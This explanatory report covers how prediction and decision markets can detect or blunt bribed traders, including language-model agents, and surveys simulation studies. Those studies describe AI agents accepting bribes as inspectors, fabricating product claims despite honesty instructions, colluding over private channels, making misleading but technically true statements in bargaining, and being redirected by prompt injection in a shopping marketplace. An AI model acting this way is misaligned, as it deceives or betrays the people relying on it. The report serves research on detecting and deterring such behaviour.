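Waiting to see more trades before accusing anyone also means missing more of the paid traders. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traders are paid, and each trader makes three trades. Accusing everyone whose first trade goes against the evidence catches 80 paid traders but also accuses 180 honest ones. Accusing only those who trade against it all three times catches 51 paid traders and accuses about 7 honest ones.

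The calculation treats each trade as independent evidence, which is wrong if an honest trader has unusual private information. Suppose one honest trader in five has a clue that contradicts the public evidence and trades on it every time, while four in five paid traders push the price every time. Trades after the first then add no evidence, and the probability that the trader is paid stays at 31%. Both kinds of trader buy when everyone else thinks the price is high enough and buy again when others push it back, yet the orders of an honest trader with an unusual clue are the ones other traders most need to take seriously.

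Some innocent explanations for suspicious trades involve no information. In the model in *When large trades are not (automatically) news* (2026), traders who supply liquidity always assign some probability to a large order coming from someone who just needed to trade. Language models also make mistakes, as when Galanis's unpaid trader bought five times too many shares. If honest agents trade against the evidence 40% of the time instead of 20%, three such trades raise the probability that a trader has been paid from 10% to only 47%.

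An agent may not ask why another trader is buying. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), which examines how language-model traders reason about rivals, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote, "The other trader has been buying, so I should align with their strategy." A paid trader would benefit from such imitation, because each follower would use its own money to push the price further in the same direction.

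### Bribes that the inspector can see

In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten language models play 22 social games. One was Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants try to get bags of goods, some containing contraband, past a player acting as sheriff. A merchant can offer a bribe, which it pays only if the sheriff lets the bag through without inspecting it.

Across 1,620 bags, contraband turned up in 85% of those that came with a bribe and 29% of the others. But the sheriffs inspected 53% of the bribed bags and 55% of the others, so on average they did not seem to treat a bribe as a warning sign. Results differed widely between models.

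| Model acting as sheriff | Bribed bags inspected | Other bags inspected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64% | 40% | +24 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82% | 70% | +12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54% | 47% | +7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84% | 79% | +5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53% | 53% | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59% | 65% | −6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 46% | −12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 36% | −16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 55% | −18 |
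| GPT-4o | 29% | 69% | −40 |

The two best models at the game were among the smallest. Qwen3 1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, came first, although it came last across all the competitive games combined. Gemma 3 4B came second. Only Gemma shows clear signs of treating a bribe as a warning. Qwen inspected nearly everything, and its five-point difference could easily be chance, given an average of about 160 bags per sheriff. Both models rarely smuggled as merchants, which may have helped their ranking.

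GPT-4o more likely let bags through for the money than because it failed to notice the bribes. It inspected most bags that came without a bribe, but let most bags with one through and took the money. An accepted bribe earned a sheriff 3.96 gold on average, compared with 3.16 for an inspection, although accepting was a poor strategy because a successful smuggler gained about 5 gold on the sheriff and the richest player won. The game therefore measures both whether the inspector will take a bribe and whether the bribe makes it suspicious. Asking the sheriff before its decision how likely the bag was to contain contraband would separate the two.

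How well a bribe predicted smuggling also depended on which model offered it. GPT-5 mini smuggled goods in 97% of the bags for which it offered a bribe and in none of the others. GPT-4o mini did so in 81% of the bags with a bribe and 90% of those without, so its bribes did not indicate smuggling. To interpret a bribe, a sheriff would have had to learn each merchant's habits, and a game of four rounds gives little opportunity for that.

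### Finding a hidden opponent

Six of the other games are closer to identifying a paid trader, because some players secretly belong to an opposing team. The players know that such opponents exist, so these games test whether they can identify an opponent, but not whether they would suspect one without being told. In Werewolves, where villagers vote to remove hidden werewolves, GPT-5 mini cast 77% of its votes for a werewolf and GPT-4o cast 76%. Random votes would have been right about 40% of the time. The four smallest models did no better than chance, and Qwen3 1.7B did much worse, at 16%. GPT-5 mini improved from 73% on the first day to 86% on the second, as evidence built up.

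A model that did well in one game could do poorly in another. Nine of the ten models did not reliably beat chance in at least one of the six games. In Insider, a group tries to guess a secret word that one player, the insider, already knows. GPT-5 mini identified the insider in 27% of its votes, compared with 25% expected from random guessing, while Qwen3 1.7B did so in 75%. Qwen3 1.7B had an easier task because its team asked such poor questions that the insider usually had to say the word itself, which revealed its role. GPT-5 mini's team found the word without help, so the insider could stay quiet.

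A paid trader has the same advantage when a decision is close, since a small push is enough and leaves little to notice.

Much of the villagers' success came from discussion. One villager, the Seer, can secretly check other players' roles and tell the rest. When He and colleagues removed discussion, the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting. The results changed less in Resistance, a game in which players choose teams for missions that hidden spies can sabotage, because players could still see proposals, votes and mission results. A market also leaves a public record of actions, but a trade is usually more ambiguous than a sabotaged mission.

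None of these ten models is among the strongest now available, so the results are a better guide to what makes a hidden opponent easy to find than to how often current models would find one.

### Trusting what other agents say

A paid trader can try to mislead others through comments as well as orders. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied how readily newer models believe a party with a stake in the outcome. A buyer and a seller had up to six rounds to agree on the price of an everyday item, such as a bag of rice, and sent each other messages along with their offers. Each had a limit, the worst price it could accept. In some trials, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the possible range of its opponent's.

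Another model, GPT-5.2, read the transcripts and rated the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4, where 2 means the uninformed side evaluated claims critically and 3 means it tended to trust them without pushing back. The table also shows the uninformed side's share of the gains from the trade.

| Model | Credulity, uninformed buyer | Credulity, uninformed seller | Share won by uninformed buyer | Share won by uninformed seller |
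|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.58 | 2.59 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 2.51 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.48 | 2.69 | 58% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that all five models were mildly credulous and that the informed side usually tried to exploit this. Its honesty scores were close to 1, the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. But the uninformed side got the better deal every time, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. The informed side moved towards the ambitious offers of an opponent that didn't know how far it could push.

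An agent can therefore sound trusting without losing money as a result. The judge also knew both limits, so it may have marked an agent credulous for believing a claim that seemed reasonable at the time. In a bribery test, the price an honest agent sets is better evidence of whether it was misled than the tone of its comments.

Some models do act on false claims, though. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistants chose restaurants or building contractors on behalf of customers. Some businesses put false material in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the assistant. The basic version told the assistant always to choose that business, and the strong version announced an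 emergency and told it to avoid the others.

| Assistant's model | Fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the strong version, with restaurants |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often redirected all payments |
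| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments, especially after fake awards and reviews | Often redirected all payments |
| Qwen3 4B | More payments, especially after fake awards and reviews | Often redirected all payments |
| Qwen3 14B | Too few purchases to tell | Too few purchases to tell |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may be harder to fool. The test was also easier than spotting a paid trader, because the manipulation was visible in the description, while a bribed trader can give a plausible reason for its order.

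In Magentic Marketplace, every model, including those that resisted false claims, strongly favoured the first proposal it received. The models chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. If trading agents give early orders similar weight, a paid trader might influence them just by moving first. Magentic Marketplace had no price that others could correct, so this would need to be tested in a market that has one.

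### Judging agents by the losses they cause

An operator could instead have a separate model read the agents' messages for signs of a corrupt deal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' messages reliably indicate what they do. The agents worked together on tasks such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings and moving patients between hospitals. Each task had a group score, and each agent's contribution to it was known.

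They measured collusion in actions by regret. An agent's regret is the most it could have added to its own part of the score by changing only its own choices. The colluders' advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the colluders. If each colluder could have gained 1 more point and each of the other agents 3, the colluders' advantage is 2. A model also scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

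The two measures can disagree because agents may talk about colluding and then do nothing harmful, or take the best jobs for themselves without saying anything suspicious. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by giving two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. Across 19 models, the message score rose by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The colluders' advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no change. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as would be expected by chance.

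Nakamura and colleagues call this pattern "collusion on paper". One cause may be a lack of skill. In a follow-up, they told agents running Kimi K2 to collude and let them choose first, but the agents still gained little, even though better choices were available. Some of the supposed plotting may also have been harmless. In one private message printed in the paper, an agent only says which job it is taking and suggests avoiding duplicates. The models with higher message scores also tended to be wordier. The experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel to coordinate on.

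When the instructions did tell the pair to maximise their joint reward, their advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Finding no harm in the first condition is therefore weak evidence about what agents would do if paid.

A tester could apply the same idea to a bribed trader by rerunning the market with an unpaid copy in its place and comparing the losses from wrong decisions. This would catch a trader that pushes the price without saying anything incriminating. It would take many runs, since unpaid agents also make mistakes that cause losses. The tester would need to suspect a particular trader already, just as the regret measure requires the auditor to know who the colluders are. An auditor who can read agents' private notes, like those in Galanis's markets, also has evidence that the other traders lack.

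Several paid traders together could also mislead honest agents that would correctly discount any one of them. When Nakamura and colleagues increased the number of agents repeating a false claim about a coworker's availability, the other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion. That response is reasonable when the sources are independent, but it would give too much weight to traders who were all paid by the same person.

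### Recognising paid traders from their trades

Economists have long tried to detect informed traders from market records. One method models each day's orders as a mix from informed and uninformed traders and estimates the informed share, called the probability of informed trading (PIN). *ForesightFlow* (2026) builds on this research to look for leaked information in prediction markets. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) infers the mix of trader types from prices and volumes, without records of individual orders. An estimate for a whole market might lead an operator to suspect a problem, but it doesn't identify individual traders.

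Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, devised a method that picks out individuals. Since a profit-maximising trader in an LMSR market moves the price to their own belief, the price a trader last left behind is an estimate of what that trader thinks. If others move the price away and the trader's view hasn't changed, the trader should push it back. For each trader, they fitted the line

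price move = α + β × (price now − price the trader last left).

A clearly negative β means the trader defends a price. For example, a trader who keeps returning the price to 0.60, raising it by 0.15 when it has fallen to 0.45 and by 0.10 when it has fallen to 0.50, has a β of −1. The method flags a trader if β is more than 1.65 standard errors below zero.

They applied this to Almanis, a forecasting site with 2,770 users that ran for about a year and a half and paid out roughly £70,000. The average market had three flagged traders, about 7% of its participants. Their trades made prices better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Their larger trades helped more, while larger trades by everyone else made prices worse. The result also held in data from four other studies that used the LMSR.

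The method would probably flag some paid traders, but it couldn't tell them from informed ones. A trader paid to keep a price at 0.60 pushes it back whenever it moves, just as a trader who believes 0.60 is correct would. Bossaerts and colleagues note that a flagged trader's belief may be wrong. They had to check flagged traders' trades against the outcomes to establish that these traders were informed as a group.

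The same check could expose a paid trader who works in many markets. Suppose informed traders move the price towards the eventual outcome in 70% of markets and paid traders do so in 40%, and that a flagged trader has a 10% chance of being paid. If the trader moves the price the right way in four of ten markets, that chance rises to 43%. If the trader does so in eight of twenty, it rises to 84%. A trader who takes only one bribe would leave no such record. An honest trader's record also varies by subject. The Almanis trader flagged most often met the test in 64 markets and failed it in 42 others.

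The method needs at least three trades by the same person in the same market, so it misses anyone who trades less often. In Galanis's nine-round markets, each agent has exactly three turns. A trader paid to move the closing price may place only one order, just before the end.

The check against outcomes has a more serious gap in decision markets. It fails for the free push, the cheapest kind of bribe, because nobody learns how the rejected campaign would have done. A tester running a simulation knows both outcomes and can still run the check, so good results in simulation would overstate how well the check works in a live decision market.

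The operators of Almanis caught one kind of cheating, in which some users opened several accounts and traded between them to move all their points to one account and win a larger payout. The operators looked for accounts that often traded one after the other, then compared their internet addresses, the dates they were opened, and whether one always gained at the other's expense. A bribe paid outside the market would not appear in the points balances, so an operator would need other records to find it.

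## Market rules that limit the damage

A trader who takes one bribe and places one order may leave too little evidence to be caught. The operator can also choose rules that make a bribed order expensive or ineffective even if nobody recognises it. Most of these rules have drawbacks in every market, including those where nobody has taken a bribe.

### Raising liquidity

The simplest setting to change is the liquidity parameter b.

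| | b = 100 | b = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid trader's expected loss from pushing a correct price of 0.40 up to 0.60 | £8.11 | £40.55 |
| Cash needed to make the push, or to reverse it | £40.55 | £202.73 |
| Price after a trader with £100 tries to reverse the push | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Price after a trader with £100 who knows the answer is Yes buys from 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Sponsor's largest possible loss (b ln 2) | £69.31 | £346.57 |

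Raising b fivefold makes it five times as expensive to push the price and to correct it. The expected profit from correcting it also rises fivefold, so the correction is still worth making for anyone who can afford it. A trader with £100 cannot, and brings the price only about halfway back. When b is low, whoever trades last can set the price with a modest sum. As b rises, the result depends more on which side has more money. A high b therefore defends well against a poorly funded briber who has bought the last turn, but works badly when a rich briber faces poor honest traders.

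Capping each trader's stake does not stop a rich briber, who can bribe more traders. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) shows that under a generalised form of the LMSR, two traders with the same beliefs move the price as far as one trader with their combined money. Ten bribed traders with £100 each therefore move the price as far as one with £1,000.

The value of extra liquidity also depends on what else the operator has improved. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a sponsor who divides a fixed budget between liquidity, monitoring for new evidence and reviewing how contracts settle. Ideal liquidity raised the market's overall score by 0.37 if it was the first improvement and by nothing if it was the last. Better information added 0.09 if it came first and 0.33 if it came last, presumably because evidence is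 little use until somebody can trade on it cheaply. This suggests that testing one rule in an otherwise poor market may misjudge the rule's value, although the simulation was not about bribery.

The LMSR fixes its liquidity parameter, b, before trading starts. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) instead blends several market makers with different levels of liquidity and adjusts the mix after each trade. In the paper's simulations, liquidity rose during sustained trading and fell as the market maker's potential losses built up. A briber might exploit this by trading heavily in one direction until liquidity fell and then moving the price cheaply, so the design needs to be tested against such a trader.

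An operator can see that b is too high if honest agents have spent all their money and still state probabilities far from the closing price. If single orders often move the price by tens of points, b is probably too low.

### Giving every option a chance

Raising b does not stop the free push, the cheapest manipulation in a decision market. With b = 500, a trader who sells campaign A to lower its price from 0.60 to 0.45 must put up £144 instead of £29, but still gets it all back when the company picks campaign B.

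Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision market can always reward honest forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The operator then divides each trader's gain or loss by the probability that the chosen option had of being picked. A trade on an option with probability d settles with probability d, and its gain or loss is multiplied by 1/d, so the trader expects the same profit as in an ordinary prediction market, however likely the option is to be chosen.

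Suppose the company runs the campaign with the higher price 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. Campaign A's true chance of success is 0.60, B's is 0.50, the liquidity parameter b is 100, and a trader sells A down from 0.60 to 0.45. The company now has a 5% chance of running A, and if it does, the operator multiplies the trader's result by 20. The trader then loses £575 if A succeeds and gains £637 if it fails, an average loss of about £90. With a 5% chance that A runs, the expected loss is £4.52, exactly what the sale would have cost without refunds.

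The lottery also benefits honest traders. In an earlier example, B's price was 0.40, and a trader who knew its real chance was 0.78 earned nothing by correcting the price because A won anyway. With the lottery, that correction is worth an expected £30.

However, the lottery does not stop bribery, and Chen, Kash and colleagues explicitly exclude outside payoffs from their analysis. Instead of selling A all the way down to 0.45, a paid trader can move both prices to about 0.55, with B just ahead, at an expected cost of £1.01. This raises B's chance of being picked from 5% to 95%, so any bribe above £1.12 makes the trade worthwhile. The table compares the rules for a trader with the last turn when a successful campaign is worth £1,000.

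| Rule | Smallest bribe that works | Operator's largest possible loss | Average cost of sometimes picking the worse campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 100, higher price always wins | 1p | £69 | £0 |
| b = 500, higher price always wins | 1p | £347 | £0 |
| b = 100, 5% chance for the other campaign | £1.12 | £1,386 | £5 |
| b = 500, 5% chance for the other campaign | £5.62 | £6,931 | £5 |
| b = 100, 1% chance for the other campaign | £1.03 | £6,931 | £1 |

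With a 5% lottery, b would have to be about 89,000 for the smallest effective bribe to be £1,000, and the operator could then lose over £1.2 million. The lottery is more useful against traders who haven't been bribed but would profit from the refund. If it stopped all such manipulation and nobody took bribes, it would pay for itself where the refund would otherwise have spoiled more than one decision in 20. The £5 in the table is the average cost when the campaigns' chances are close. If their chances were 0.90 and 0.10, picking the worse one 5% of the time would cost an average of £40 per decision.

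Giving the worse option a smaller chance of being chosen means fewer bad choices but a larger possible payout. Chen, Kash and colleagues suggest giving each option the smallest chance that the operator's budget allows, then adding the remaining probability to the best option. For example, if B's price has fallen from 0.50 to 0.20, the operator would owe traders at most £47 on B before scaling. A budget of £940 covers 20 times that amount, so B needs at least a 1 in 20 (5%) chance.

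Traders face larger losses as well. The £575 loss above comes from a sale that would normally risk only £29, so the operator must demand a large deposit or accept that some traders won't be able to pay. Wang and Pfeiffer built a version of the lottery market with tradable contracts. Wenlong Wang's later thesis, *Decision Markets Implementations* (2023), describes contracts that can shift the worst losses between the operator, the traders and outside insurers.

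The hardest part may be keeping the promise to follow the lottery. Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who uses a market to choose between two software developers and must sometimes hire the one expected to be slower, which they call "simply not credible". Wang raises an ethical objection for doctors, who would have to give some patients the treatment that looks worse. If traders expect the operator to ignore an inconvenient draw, they can again push prices without risking a loss. An outsider can check whether the operator follows the lottery by counting how often the less favoured option runs. If the lottery truly picks that option 5% of the time, the chance that it never runs in 100 decisions is only 0.6%.

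Language models may also fail to respond to a rare but large loss. A tester should compare how often paid traders push the price with and without the lottery. If the rate doesn't change, the lottery isn't deterring them, even though it restores the cost in theory.

### Avoiding the lottery

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes a way to always choose the option that looks best. Traders forecast a proxy, a quantity that is correlated with an option's success and that the operator will learn whichever option it chooses. The company might test both campaigns on a small group of customers, keep the results private, and pay traders for predicting them. Because it would see both results, it would have no trades to refund. In Wang's simulations, agents that learned to forecast proxies did as well as a statistical model given all the agents' information.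 A briber could still pay a trader to predict a bad test result for A, or corrupt the test itself.

An operator could also collect sealed forecasts. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, an operator can reward honesty without a lottery if everyone reports at the same time, because nobody then knows whether their own report will change the decision. Simultaneous reporting would also remove the advantage of trading last. But agents would have no price to learn from, and in Galanis's harder puzzles, learning from the price was the only way to find the answer.

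The operator could also skip the market and ask one expert which option to choose. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that an operator can make an honest recommendation the expert's best policy for many kinds of goals, again without a lottery. For example, an expert who receives 2% of the £1,000 from a successful campaign expects £12 from A and £10 from B, so recommends A. A bribe of just over £2 to recommend B would reverse that, and nobody else could correct the recommendation.

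Deterministic rules may do less harm in practice than the theory allows. In one of Wang's simulations, three agents learned to distort their reports under such a rule, yet their combined forecast was accurate. Nobody bribed those agents, however, and a briber who paid only one of them could make the combined forecast less accurate.

### Offsetting a known interest

If the operator knows what a trader stands to gain from a decision, it can cancel that gain. Boutilier calls this a compensation rule. It pays the expert an ordinary score for accuracy, minus the expert's private benefit from whichever decision follows.

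Suppose the weather forecaster from the earlier example gets £20 if the mayor rents the banquet hall, which she does when the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%. The mayor pays for accuracy as usual but deducts £20 if she rents the hall. The two amounts cancel out, so the forecaster's total pay depends only on accuracy.

A forecaster might refuse to work on those terms. The mayor can get the same effect by paying an extra £20 when she uses the park, but she is then matching the bribe and would have to pay £200 if the briber offered £200. Boutilier notes that the necessary payments are small when experts have little at stake or want much the same thing as the decision-maker. In a market, the subsidy can grow in proportion to the number of traders with a stake.

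The rule fails when the payment is secret, because the mayor doesn't know what to deduct. Boutilier proves that if the mayor knows each possible benefit to within £10, and consistently uses, say, the bottom of the range, the forecaster can gain at most £10 by lying. In a market with b = 100, that would be enough for a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 20% to report 40%. The mayor has no range to use for a bribe she has never heard of.

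Overestimating the kickback can also lead an honest forecaster to misreport. If the mayor deducts £20 for a kickback that doesn't exist, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 45% will report just under the 40% threshold to avoid the deduction, at an expected cost of only 51p. An operator who uses the rule should therefore check whether forecasts bunch near the threshold. Bunching just below it suggests that the deduction is too large, while bunching just above it suggests that the deduction is too small.

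Two of Boutilier's other suggestions need less information. The mayor could keep her threshold secret, which weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. She could also choose a scoring rule that penalises errors most heavily near the threshold, where a small lie changes the decision.

Raising the reward for accuracy can outbid a bribe of limited size, but only if the trader can't influence how the operator judges accuracy. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies paid advice that a language model may grade, and shows that honesty remains the best policy if

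γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more an honest report earns than a dishonest one under fair grading, D is the adviser's outside interest in the decision, L is the most the adviser's payment can change with the grade, and ε measures how far the adviser's own report can shift the grade. With γ = £8, L = £100 and ε = 0.03, the condition guarantees honesty against bribes of up to γ − 2Lε = £2. Doubling all the rewards raises this to £4. But if ε is 0.05, 2Lε is £10, which is more than γ, so the guarantee fails even without a bribe. Doubling the rewards doesn't restore it, because both amounts double. This matters if the model that decides whether a campaign succeeded also reads the traders' arguments.

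### Mixing models and roles

Begin and colleagues tried three remedies for the shared mistakes of identical models, in markets where every agent was honest.

- Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the average correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44. The effective number of independent forecasters rose from 1.57 to 2.05. Accuracy was 73.2% compared with 70.4%, a difference well within the margins of error.
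- Varying how random the agents' word choices were reduced the correlation to 0.45, but accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points.
- Mixing model families gave the lowest correlation, 0.40, or about 2.2 effective forecasters.

The last figure probably overstates how much a simple mixture helps. In a comparison of four model families, agents from different families had an average correlation of 0.40, while pairs of Llama agents had a correlation of 0.59 and pairs of Qwen agents 0.61. In a market with five Llama and five Qwen agents, 20 of the 45 pairs come from the same family, so the average correlation is about 0.49, equivalent to 1.9 independent forecasters. If every pair had a correlation of 0.40, even an unlimited number of agents, all from different families, would be equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent forecasters. The exact figures may not hold for larger, current models.

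Using diverse traders should make it harder to find a question that fools them all, but it can also make it more likely that at least one will take a bribe. Suppose each of three traders has a 30% chance of accepting a certain offer. If they are identical copies that always respond alike, the chance that all three accept is 30%, and so is the chance that at least one does. If they respond independently, the chance that all accept falls to 3%, but the chance that at least one does rises to 66%. A mixed market is therefore safer when a briber needs several traders, but more exposed when one trader can decide the result, as in the free push. Begin and colleagues did not test these mixtures against adversaries, so a bribery test should include both kinds of market.

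They recommend that platforms track the effective number of forecasters and consider disclosing which model each trader uses. Chen, Peng and colleagues likewise argue that agreement among copies of one agent should count as a single source. In their simulation, paying a monitoring agent for every report led it to repeat old evidence, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per run. Rewarding only new evidence avoided this. An operator can check whether diversity reduces shared errors by giving the traders questions with known answers and measuring how often they get the same ones wrong.

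### Penalising a bad record

Reputation systems punish traders after the fact, often without proof of wrongdoing. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one on a simulated shopping site in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. The sellers were language models that invented product features to win customers. Under competition, their fabrication rates were 63% to 80% even when they were instructed to be honest. The site could not check the claims and had only complaints as evidence, some of which satisfied buyers had made by mistake.

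Their penalty reduces a seller's reputation by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the seller's complaint rate, r is its current reputation from 0 to 1, and c and λ set the severity. The site forgives complaints up to τ, which Yang and colleagues set at about 7.5%, somewhat above the rate of mistaken complaints. The penalty is heavier for sellers with a good reputation because buyers check their claims less carefully.

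Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but lost between 4% and 11% under the other penalties, which had no such allowance. The penalty alone hardly changed how much the models lied. They became more honest only when the program added a note after each fall in reputation, prompting the seller to reconsider what it had recently done. When the note stayed in memory, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Explaining the penalty in the prompt was much less effective. All four models are now old, and newer ones may connect a penalty to its cause without help.

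An operator can't rely on that note in an open market, where outsiders run the trading agents and decide what they read. Innocent errors are also much more common in forecasting. In the earlier example of a trader who works in many markets, informed traders moved the price the wrong way in 30% of markets and paid traders did so in 60%. If the operator penalised only traders who were wrong in more than 45% of their markets, then after ten markets it would penalise 15% of informed traders and miss 17% of paid ones. After 40 markets, those figures would fall to about 1.5% and 4%.

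Yang and colleagues found that their penalty stopped working when complaints about liars became hard to distinguish from background noise, and they did not test sellers who collude. In a forecasting market, the penalty could also discourage honest traders from taking unpopular but correct positions. The operator should therefore check whether it makes markets without secret payments less accurate.

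### Mediation

A mediator can prevent some kinds of cheating instead of punishing them. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 barter three goods over 200 rounds. An agent could take another's goods and deliver nothing in return. Under mediation, two agents could hand a trade to a neutral program that ensured both sides delivered. The experimenters gradually added 16 hostile agents that always cheated.

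Honest agents gained 1,556 points in total with mediation, 1,209 with communication alone, 1,105 with public reputation scores, and 685 when agents could pay to punish one another. Ng and Shen then had language models attack the mediated market. In the most effective attack, the models cited real trades but added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. Combined with bait offers, this reduced the honest agents' gains by 13%.

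Each of these results comes from a single run. One of the early attacks appeared to increase the honest agents' gains by 14%, so a 13% fall could also be chance. The gap between mediation and the worst mechanisms is larger, so it is less likely to be chance.

Little of this carries over to forecasting, because an LMSR market maker already collects the money before it issues shares. A bribed trader pays in full and delivers everything it owes, so its trade does harm only by putting false information into the price. The attack is more relevant than the defence, because a paid trader could make similar claims in its public comments ("trader 2 is only buying to protect an earlier bet"). A tester should therefore measure whether the market does better without comments.

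Mediation could help when a decision depends on a promise. If campaign B's agency may not do the work it has promised, the company can withhold the agency's fee until the work is finished.

### Human gatekeepers

Promises of this kind are one reason to have a person screen proposals before anyone trades on them. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, argues that a market open to any proposal is unsafe because the proposer can profit from manipulating it. The post considers organisations that adopt a proposal if the market prices their token at least 2% higher with the proposal than without it.

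In one example, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting that the organisation does not need. Traders think each token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. The proposer keeps the PASS price at $1.02 by buying every PASS token on offer, overpaying by 4 cents per token. If other traders sell 10 million tokens, the proposer spends $400,000 on overpayments and receives $1 million. The scheme would lose money only if they sold more than 25 million, and many holders won't sell because they want to keep their tokens.

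Other proposals distort the comparison even when no price is false. A company that supplies a vital service can ask for too much money and threaten to leave if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the FAIL price, so paying looks better. A proposer can also leave out important details, and traders who think the plan is probably bad may then avoid betting against it in case those details turn out to be good.

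Timing can have a similar effect. Suppose a $600,000 marketing campaign has a 20% chance of securing a partnership that would make it worth $1.2 million, and is otherwise worth $100,000. On average, the organisation would lose $280,000. But if news about the partnership is due before trading ends, the proposal will pass mainly when the news is good. Traders therefore price PASS tokens as if the partnership will be secured, and the resulting high price can get the proposal adopted before the news arrives.

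The post recommends a lottery for this last problem. In most cases, the organisation would follow the market and cancel all trades. In the rest, it would decide at random and settle the trades, so that PASS prices no longer reflect only the lucky cases. If 10% of decisions were random, the organisation would pick the worse of two options 5% of the time. Most trades would never settle, so a false trade would cost much less than in an ordinary market unless the organisation also scaled up the payouts.

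For the other problems, the post relies mainly on reviewers to reject vague proposals, threats and unenforceable promises. It concedes that this gives the reviewers power over the whole system, since they could admit their own harmful proposals and block everyone else's. A briber could then pay a reviewer instead of the traders.

One commenter on the post calls the danger more theoretical than practical. The commenter would value a token 5% to 10% lower, not just 1% or 2%, if an exploitative proposal passed, because more such proposals would probably follow. In the consulting example, a 5% discount would raise the cost of manipulation to $700,000, still less than the $1 million prize. A 10% discount would raise it to $1.2 million and make the attack unprofitable. A larger discount should also lead more holders to sell. The post's author replies that adopting one bad proposal doesn't necessarily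 make the next more likely to pass, and that some holders would still refuse to sell. Both use invented numbers, and neither offers data on how often such attacks succeed.

Even an honest reviewer can't stop bribery when the proposal is good and a trader is secretly paid, because the payment doesn't appear in the proposal's text. Reviewers do less harm if they must publish their reasons, may not trade, and can only exclude proposals, not choose the winner. To check on them, the organisation could send a random sample of their rejections to a second panel and compare how often the reviewers' own proposals get through with how often other proposals do.
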